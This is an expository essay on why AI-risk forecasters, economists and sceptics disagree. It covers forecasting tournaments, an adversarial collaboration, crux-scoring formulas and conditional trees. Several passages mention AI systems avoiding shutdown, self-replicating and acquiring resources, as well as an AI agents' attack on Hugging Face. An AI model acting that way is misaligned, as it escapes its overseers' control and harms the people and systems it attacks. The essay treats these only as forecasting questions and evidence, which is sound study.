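| Its expected effect on participation in 2030 | +1 point | +2 points |
| Support a basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Its expected effect on participation in 2030 | −2 points | −1 point |

Economists and the public both expected a job guarantee to bring people into the labour force and to change growth by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the public was four times as likely as economists to support it. The two groups' forecasts for basic income differed by about as much, but their support differed much less. Support didn't follow the forecasts among economists either. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most of the six policies, but supported it the least. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, yet 62.3% supported it.

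The disagreement between economists and the public may still come from their forecasts rather than their values. Several economists wrote that guaranteed jobs would be unproductive make-work or would draw people away from better uses of their time. Those are forecasts too, about effects that the two measures capture poorly. Members of the public may also have had factual reasons, such as a belief that the workers would repair roads nobody else would pay to repair.

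Researchers could find out by asking both groups what the programme would cost, what its workers would produce and how many of them would otherwise be unemployed. They could then compare economists with members of the public who gave similar answers. If the gap in support disappeared, it would have come from different forecasts. If it remained, the researchers could ask each person whether they would rather live in an economy with higher output and more people out of work, or one with lower output and a job for everyone who wants one.

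## Having opposed experts work through the dispute together

A survey can show which step a disagreement comes from, but respondents never have to respond to each other's reasons. An economist who expects 3% growth from superhuman AI does not hear why someone else expects 30%, and the researchers do not learn whether either would change their mind. Researchers can find out through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree on the methods beforehand and try to establish why they differ.

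### The procedure

The organisers choose people who disagree strongly, can explain their reasons and are willing to work with an opponent. The participants then agree on definitions so they don't spend weeks arguing about different events. Each also writes down a forecast before the discussion starts, which lets the organisers measure any change.

Next, each side summarises the other's argument until the other side accepts the summary. Ana, who expects AI to make most households poorer, might say that Ben is more hopeful because he trusts politicians. Ben would reply that he doesn't trust them but thinks people who have lost their wages will still have votes. To answer that argument, Ana might look at how democracies have treated large numbers of unemployed voters.

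The two sides then try to name findings that would change their minds, before the results are known. Finally, everyone forecasts again and explains any change. Without these explanations, the organisers might credit the discussion for changes that had other causes, such as both sides moving closer together after reading the same news.

A collaboration that changes nobody's mind can still be useful. If each side can state the other's case and still disagrees as much as before, more explanation is unlikely to help.

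### The tournament of 2022

Before the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with a small group, it ran the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in nuclear, biological or climate risks rather than AI. Participants forecast dozens of events, first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's summary of its reasoning.

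Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then, so the institute had to reward something other than accuracy. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that participants had reason to explain themselves clearly and could win rewards for predicting the probabilities that the other group would report. The institute reasoned that nobody could do this well without understanding the other side's most persuasive arguments. The reward gave participants no reason to agree with their opponents, since a superforecaster could predict the experts' answer perfectly and still think it was wrong.

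The table gives the final median forecasts. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year | 2.5% | 25% |

On the last question, according to Asterisk Magazine, the superforecasters started at 5% and the AI experts at 25%. After months of argument, the superforecasters had halved their estimate and the experts' median had not changed, so the experts' figure went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times. People can answer that question without any view about whether AI is dangerous, so the two groups must disagree about how much AI will change the world, as well as about the harm it might do.

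They disagreed much less about the near future. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Both dates turned out to be too late, but the five-year gap between them could hardly explain an eightfold difference in their forecasts of extinction.

Readers of the results suspected that the groups had never properly engaged. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that two months of discussion among a dozen other topics was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant from the other side, admitted that he was not ready to argue with smart people who thought AI was hype. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten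 such skeptics existed. Another participant recalled that his team's discussion dwindled over the months.

### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to test these complaints, with fewer people, a single subject and much more time. From the tournament they recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. For the worried group, they looked for 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and added AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

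The study ran through April and May. The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, which argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. They also monitored an online forum and stepped in when a discussion turned hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

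The table shows each group's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group ended up almost agreeing, at 2% and 2.4%. Most people were much further apart, and few of them moved because of anything an opponent had said. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had reacted more strongly than they expected after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. Someone can change their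 mind in this way about which path the world will take and still think the default path is as dangerous as before. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which is too small a change to count as persuasion.

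Many sceptics still considered their own risk estimates worryingly high. One said that for a sceptic "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. A campaigner might therefore have been able to win their support for precautions without changing their forecasts.

### Four hypotheses

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the persistent gap. One was that the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments or understood them. To check, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everybody is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical and that people would probably learn to control AI. The worried group attributed nearly the same arguments to the sceptics. The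 sceptics could likewise explain why alignment might be hard, why competition could make companies careless, and why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

The two sides sometimes made the same argument in reverse. Several sceptics said extinction would require a long series of failures, while one worried participant said survival would require a long series of successes. Carlsmith's reviewers had also argued over which of these two framings to use.

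The sceptics listed caution among the best arguments for concern far more often than the worried group did, on the grounds that a possible disaster deserves preparation even if it is unlikely. This is a reason to take precautions, but it could not have changed the sceptics' forecasts because it doesn't show that disaster is more likely.

The evidence that the two sides understood each other is good but incomplete. Asterisk Magazine describes the participants as summarising each other's arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but the researchers inferred understanding by comparing the lists of arguments and did not directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven sceptics and six worried participants were generally satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied, and some said that their opponents had misunderstood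 them. A person can also list an argument correctly without understanding it well enough to see why others find it convincing.

Another possibility was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree once they know what has happened. But on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

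The groups differed much more over the longer term. One group put AI's displacement of humans at 2045 and the other at 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond. But their answers were surprisingly close when the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

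That question changed both the period and the outcome, so it doesn't show which change brought the groups together. Another question in the study kept the 2100 deadline but asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period. The median answers were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. A broader outcome was therefore not enough to produce agreement, and the longer period probably explains much of the agreement on the thousand-year question. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100.

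So some of the dispute is about when the danger will come. If most of it lies centuries away, people can learn from many generations of weaker systems, but if AI takes over running the world around 2045, they have less than twenty years to do so. The two dates exaggerate the difference somewhat, because participants may have pictured different things. Someone who imagines people following the advice of loyal AI systems could say either that AI has displaced humans as the main force in the world or that humans are still in charge.

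The fourth hypothesis was that the groups disagree about more than AI, and the researchers found signs of this throughout. Besides starting from different historical comparisons, the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants would rely on a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting, but said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour seriously. There have since been some, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

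The researchers subtitled their first report "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". The peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), has the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### Weak arguments and strong priors

The Asterisk Magazine essay, whose writer doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, offers an explanation for these results. The arguments on both sides are weak, so hearing them should not change people's minds much. Their forecasts come mostly from priors shaped by a lifetime of evidence, hardly any of it about AI.

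The essay concedes that this is close to a tautology, since one could define a weak argument as one that fails to persuade. It therefore looks at the arguments themselves, such as Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. Readers will favor the assumptions that match what they already expect, so people on both sides can finish the paper with their views unchanged.

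In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out such a stalemate. It concerns two people who start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The two probabilities must then be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

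The proof works because each person's estimate is evidence for the other. If Hana and Ivan share a prior and Hana announces 20%, Ivan can infer that she has seen something alarming, and he should raise his own estimate. If his estimate is still low, she can infer that he has seen something reassuring, and she should lower hers. They can repeat this until neither learns anything more from the other's estimate.

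In the 2023 study, participants spent weeks discussing each other's forecasts, so they came fairly close to meeting the condition of common knowledge. They did not meet the condition of a shared prior, because one group started from the slowness of most historical change and the other from the extinction of mammoths. Real people also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but even two perfect reasoners with priors that far apart could have kept disagreeing.

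The study's final medians, 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics, show how hard it is to close such a gap by argument. In terms of odds, the first is about 200 times the second. Suppose both sides agree that some new fact is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds double. The sceptic moves from 0.12% to 0.24% and the worried participant from 20% to 33%, so they end up further apart in percentage points. If the fact were ten thousand times as likely, they would reach 92% and 99.96% and largely agree, but a video call seldom produces evidence that strong.

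Distrust of long arguments has a similar effect. Suppose a sceptic accepts that the case for catastrophe, if sound, would justify a probability of 30%, but thinks that only one in a hundred such arguments is sound. Hearing the case adds 0.3 percentage points to his forecast. A clearer presentation won't help much, because he distrusts the whole class of arguments. A list of past cases in which such reasoning correctly predicted something new would impress him more.

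Deference to peers may also have kept the two groups' forecasts apart. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it could also be conformity. Either way, a group whose members wait for one another can be slow to react. Organisers could reduce this by collecting the second round of forecasts privately and publishing them all at once.

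The sceptics and the concerned participants were probably both harder to persuade than an ordinary economist or engineer would be. The sceptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction below 1%, so they had already had months to hear the other side. Open Philanthropy staff recommended people who could present the case for concern clearly, and such people have usually thought about it for years. But selection cannot fully explain why the two sides did not converge, because the tournament did not recruit people for holding opposite views on AI, and its two groups did not converge either.

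Different priors are the explanation that best fits both studies. From the outside, though, a strong prior is hard to tell apart from a distrust of theory, since both make a person discount the same arguments. The explanation also fits cases where people changed their minds without an opponent winning an argument. Half of the worried participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023 did so because of events outside the study, and Patel brought his date for superintelligence forward after AI's advances in mathematics.

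### A joint statement

Opponents can also write down together what they agree on. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues did this for two of the main positions on AI in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The five writers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had helped write *AI 2027*. The two sides already knew each other's arguments well, because Kokotajlo had debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Lifland had debated Kapoor.

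Most usefully, both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of tasks. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon, which the AI Futures Project had already traced to a disagreement about AI self-improvement.

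Kapoor and the others also agreed on a good deal of policy. They think that because nobody has solved alignment, developers should not rely on training alone to make AI safe, and AI should not control critical systems on its own. Companies should be open about what they build and let independent auditors examine it. Governments should be able to track what the industry is doing and should not let AI improve itself where nobody is watching. Both camps want AI's spread through the economy to benefit people.

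Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion, but they can support watching for one because doing so imposes little burden. In the earlier formula, c is small enough that the threshold is below both sides' probabilities. The two sides would find it harder to agree on a more burdensome measure, such as a long pause.

Experts can also easily agree on the wording of a joint statement without agreeing on a forecast. The five writers accept that AI may still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, but someone could sign that sentence whether they thought this 10% or 90% likely. If each writer had given a probability for every point, readers could have seen how much the writers agreed, and could have asked a year later whose estimates had changed.

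### An exchange of letters

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander entered a dispute of this kind himself, without moderators or agreed definitions. He had been annoyed by some posts by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers most stories of AI catastrophe preposterous. On 20 September he challenged Pinker on the social network X to a public debate, with money at stake and the audience voting on the result.

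In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate. He argued that such debates force a complicated subject into two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, in which he agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to confront him with his own words.

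The letters did discuss the substance of the dispute. Pinker argues, among other things, that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He pointed out that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that the next models did better each time. In 2022 the argument was about whether AI would learn to add one trophy to two, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander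 also cited research showing that mental abilities tend to go together, within species and across them. The same is true of AI models, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills. It does less to answer Pinker's point that knowledge comes from experiment, because a system could be better than people at every mental task and still have to wait months for a drug trial or for a factory to be built. That point is part of the dispute over bottlenecks, which Erdil and Kokotajlo, as well as Jones and Tonetti and their critics, have covered in more detail than either letter-writer needed to.

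In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker describing such estimates as "moods with decimal points". If that is how he sees them, he would be difficult to recruit for an adversarial collaboration, which would need a first forecast from him to measure whether his view had changed.

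Robbins's parody, written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, also summarises the whole exchange. Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it now. But Alexander thinks a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours would be necessary if alignment research failed, so their agreement about a ban depends on how that research goes. They also favour different rules. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power.

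Pinker and Alexander's most useful disagreement is about whether AI will keep depending on people. AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, and Pinker regards this dependence as protection against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand control of chips and electricity over to AI, presumably because it would do the work better. Both could be right at different dates, so they would have to say when the protection would end. Pinker wrote in his first letter that he too values bets, provided someone can check the predictions. The two could bet on whether, by the end of 2030, any company will have run a large data centre for a month with no people on site.

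## Finding questions whose answers would narrow the gap

A bet on whether a company can run a data centre with nobody on site would settle that question, but it would narrow the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander about extinction only if the result changed what at least one of them expects to happen to humanity. The answers to many prominent questions about AI would change hardly anyone's mind about that. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore spent much of their 2023 study looking for better questions, and used two formulas to measure how good each one was.

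### Writing a candidate crux

A good crux is a question about whether something anyone can observe will happen by a set date. "Will AI have become dangerous by 2030?" is a poor one, because two people could watch the same events and answer differently. A good crux also needs a link to the long-run outcome, which comes from two conditional forecasts of how likely that outcome is if the event happens and how likely it is if the event doesn't.

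The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers developed the most promising into 37 questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. They gave the probability of the crux, P(C), and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the crux happened, P(U given C). From these answers and each person's overall probability of catastrophe, P(U), the organisers calculated the remaining number:

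P(U given not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)) / (1 − P(C)).

An alarming event is a useless crux if it wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, an alias for one of the sceptics. Eve thought it 15% likely that by 2030 at least half of the ten most costly cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would have killed or injured a hundred people. But Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened.

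An event that would greatly change someone's mind may also be a weak crux if that person hardly expects it. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for two AI disasters within three years, the second of which kills at least 100,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. This would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave it only a one in 400 chance, so the sceptics would probably learn very little from waiting to see whether it happens.

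### What one person expects to learn

The value of information (VOI) combines how likely an answer is with how far it would move someone. Rosenberg and colleagues base it on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. VOI is the improvement in this score that a person expects from learning whether the crux happened:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U)).

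KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Using logarithms gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than subtracting one probability from the other would. This matters when half of the participants start near zero.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with two forecasters, each of whom gives a crux a 20% chance. The worried one puts catastrophe at 25%, and would move to 6.2% if the crux happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Both sets of numbers are consistent, because the two possible later forecasts average out to the present one:

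0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%.

Using base-10 logarithms, the crux has a VOI of 0.0127 for the worried forecaster and 0.0023 for the sceptic. But the sceptic has much less uncertainty to remove. The maximum VOI, from learning whether catastrophe will happen, is 0.244 for the worried forecaster and 0.024 for the sceptic. The crux provides about 5% of that maximum for the worried forecaster and 9.5% for the sceptic. These shares match what the median participant in each group could expect from their own best question.

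The averaging rule also means that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or more, since 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### When two people can expect to agree more

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. Let a and b be their present probabilities of catastrophe, a₁ and b₁ their probabilities if the crux happens, and a₀ and b₀ their probabilities if it doesn't. Then

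VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)],

where D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a). The weight w is a compromise between their two probabilities for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds, so a 60% chance and a 10% chance combine to 29%. A positive VOD means that the two should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means that they should disagree more.

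A very informative question may still do nothing to narrow a gap on average. Suppose the worried forecaster and the sceptic above had been answering the same question. They are now 24 percentage points apart. The gap would be 2.8 points if the crux happened and 29.3 if it didn't. With a 20% chance of the crux happening, the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, which is still 24 points.

This isn't a coincidence. If both people give the crux the same probability q, then a = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀, and b is the same kind of average. Subtracting one from the other gives

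a − b = q × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q) × (a₀ − b₀).

The absolute size of an average is never more than the average of the absolute sizes, so

|a − b| ≤ q × |a₁ − b₁| + (1 − q) × |a₀ − b₀|.

The left side is the present gap and the right side is the expected gap, so the gap can be expected to stay the same or grow, but not to shrink. It is expected to grow if which person has the higher estimate depends on the answer. For example, two people may both estimate 10% but disagree about whether a treaty would be good news, so that a treaty would move one to 20% and the other to zero. The same limit applies to D because KL is convex, so VOD is never positive for people who agree on how likely the crux is.

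A crux can narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose two invented people, Julia and Karl, disagree in this way. Julia gives a crux a 60% chance, and puts catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her overall probability of catastrophe is 20%. Karl gives the crux a 10% chance, and puts catastrophe at 5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't, so his overall probability is just under 1%. They are 19 points apart now, and would be 25 points apart if the crux happened and 4.5 if it didn't. If we weight the crux at 35%, halfway between their probabilities, the expected gap is about 12 points. With the report's weight of 29%, the expected gap is about 10 points and D falls by 63%.

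Julia expects Karl's forecast to rise once the crux is resolved, so the average gap afterwards is 16.8 points by her probabilities. Karl expects her forecast to fall, so the average gap is only 6.6 points by his. They could bet on the crux now, and the answer would also show which of them had forecast it better.

### What the 2023 search found

The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

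Even so, it would remove only 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair, a sceptic called Blake and a worried participant called Yael. Yael gave the crux a 31.5% chance of happening, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance, and would keep the chance of catastrophe very close to 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore widen if the crux happened and narrow if it didn't.

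The 5.35% figure refers to D, not to percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues convert it into a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one point. Nearly all of that fall depends on Blake's view that the crux is unlikely. The gap would hardly change under Yael's probabilities.

One group would often learn little or nothing from the answers that would be most informative to the other. The table shows each group's median value of information (VOI) as a share of the maximum.

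| What might happen by about 2030 | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds the dangerous abilities described above | 1.35% | 0.90% |
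| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0% | 0% |

The questions that could change the worried group's minds are mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' are about whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would try to. A solution to alignment would cut the median worried participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but would leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Research that settled one group's doubts might therefore not interest the other.

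Some questions would probably widen the gap. A worried participant called Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and would move to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the chance at one in a billion, would ignore the researchers either way. Claire also thought they were only 1% likely to halve their estimates, so the answer that leaves Riley more worried gets more weight, and the expected gap rises from 30 percentage points to about 33.

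Growth of 4% was a weak crux because many participants saw no clear connection with AI risk and did not think it would be surprising. The American economy grew that fast in the late 1990s. Growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year by 2070 would surprise people more, and whether it will happen was the worried group's most informative question. But ten of the 22 participants thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it. The two sides could therefore agree about whether AI will cause explosive growth without getting any closer on the danger.

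With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues drew thousands of simulated groups from the real participants to see how often the order changed, and only a few questions near the top kept their places. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, and a list of questions about one outcome can miss those differences. It suggests taking the other person's model and filling in one's own probabilities, as the superforecasters did with Carlsmith's six premises.

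### The cruxes in December 2026

One of the 37 questions has already been answered yes. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The median worried participant had put the chance of a yes at 10%, and the median sceptic had put it at 20%.

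Both groups' own forecasts imply that it should make little difference whether AI solves such a problem. The worried group's median risk was 20% if AI solved one and 23.75% if it didn't, and the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. But Patel, who was not in the study, moved his date for superintelligence years earlier, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. His example suggests that people may learn more from an event than they expect to when they read a one-sentence description of it, although an earlier date isn't the same as a higher risk.

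The evaluator question is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that they could break into Hugging Face, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. That could happen at any time, but the question can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. Participants can still update their forecasts before then. If Yael had expected half of her 31.5% probability to fall before 2027, and no evaluator had found all three abilities by then, she should now lower her probability for the crux to about 19% and her probability of catastrophe from 22.9% to 21.5%.

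The second-best shared crux was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month. Both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. Epoch AI estimates that the usual pace is far slower. At tenfold a year, near the high end of its estimates, a hundredfold fall takes two years.

There is some evidence on the two questions about people changing their minds. Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers on the list. His 50% chance of disaster applies only if AI development goes as fast as possible, so it does not directly answer the question, but it does not suggest that he has become less worried. When the institute surveyed seven of the sceptical superforecasters again in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the chance of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to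 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs, so the median was still far below 5%. The institute could survey them again at any time.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree shows how cruxes combine, which a list of separate cruxes doesn't. Someone may be unworried by either of two warning signs alone but very alarmed by both together. The tree arranges the questions by date. It starts from today's probability of the outcome and splits at the first question into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Each branch splits again at a later question, where the probability of a "yes" may depend on the earlier answer, and every path ends in its own probability of the outcome. The average of these final probabilities, weighted by how likely each path is, must equal the starting probability.

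*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this structure to find better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer typically asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would greatly raise the risk of extinction from AI, then assumed that it had happened and asked for another by 2050, and then another by 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the 2023 study spent about a minute on a rough forecast for each question, then longer on a shortlist.

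For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews had on average nine times as much VOI, measured as a share of the maximum, as the popular ones. Among later questions, they had eleven times as much, but that difference could have been due to chance. Learning the answers to popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models would barely have changed the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions, because the researchers had shortlisted them partly by the same superforecasters' quick answers but chose the others for their popularity.

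One person's answers could also strongly affect a question's average score. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of voting, travel, the internet, housing or their own money. Its average score was 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster scored it at 25% and the other seven averaged about half a percent. That superforecaster gave the event only a one in 200 chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their original estimate came from scenarios in which the event occurs.

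Seven of the superforecasters then completed a full tree with four questions: the one about shutting people out, whether extinction-level pathogens would become cheap and practical to make, whether AI would accidentally kill over a million people without an effective response, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system that sought power. They estimated the probability of each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the chance of extinction if it occurred. Their average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.94%. It would rise more than tenfold if all four events happened and fall by about 70% if none did. They thought it less than 3% likely that both the pathogens and the accidental deaths would occur, but the combinations that included both accounted for nearly a fifth of the total risk.

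The distant questions were much more informative for a separate group of 11 worried experts, who each rated only some of the questions. Questions due in 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum score, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030. The highest-scoring question, at nearly 15%, was whether in 2070 there would still be no AGI that passed tests of both ability and alignment.

The interviews took a lot of work, and the experts were more willing to suggest questions than to rate them. To spread some of the work, the institute opened its four most informative questions to the public in August 2024, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). For each question, anyone can forecast the chance of extinction twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

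### Unclear answers, impossible forecasts and late cruxes

Even the best shared crux leaves room for argument. An AI system that "avoids being shut down" might keep copies of itself with several cloud companies, so that one takes over when another stops, or it might have to break into a guarded data centre and hide there, which is much harder. If a worried participant pictures the harder version and a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the wording, their conditional forecasts describe different events. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to decide cases that have no clear source for the answer. Its members would need both sides' trust. For a question about regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues planned a panel with equal numbers of people recommended by each group. For the question about a solution to alignment, they let the worried group choose the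 judges, which may help explain why the sceptics would have ignored the verdict.

People also give conditional forecasts that contradict their other forecasts. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 3%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and says that catastrophe would be 20% likely if the crux happened. The chance that both happen would then be 4%, which is more than the 3% they gave for catastrophe overall. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 such forecasts, about 2% of the total. Dropping them may hide some of the strongest effects, as with the contradictory growth forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey.

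Consistent answers can be unreliable too. When the worried participants spent ten minutes on the pair of AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if both happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. Many also said new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them then lowered theirs that spring because governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

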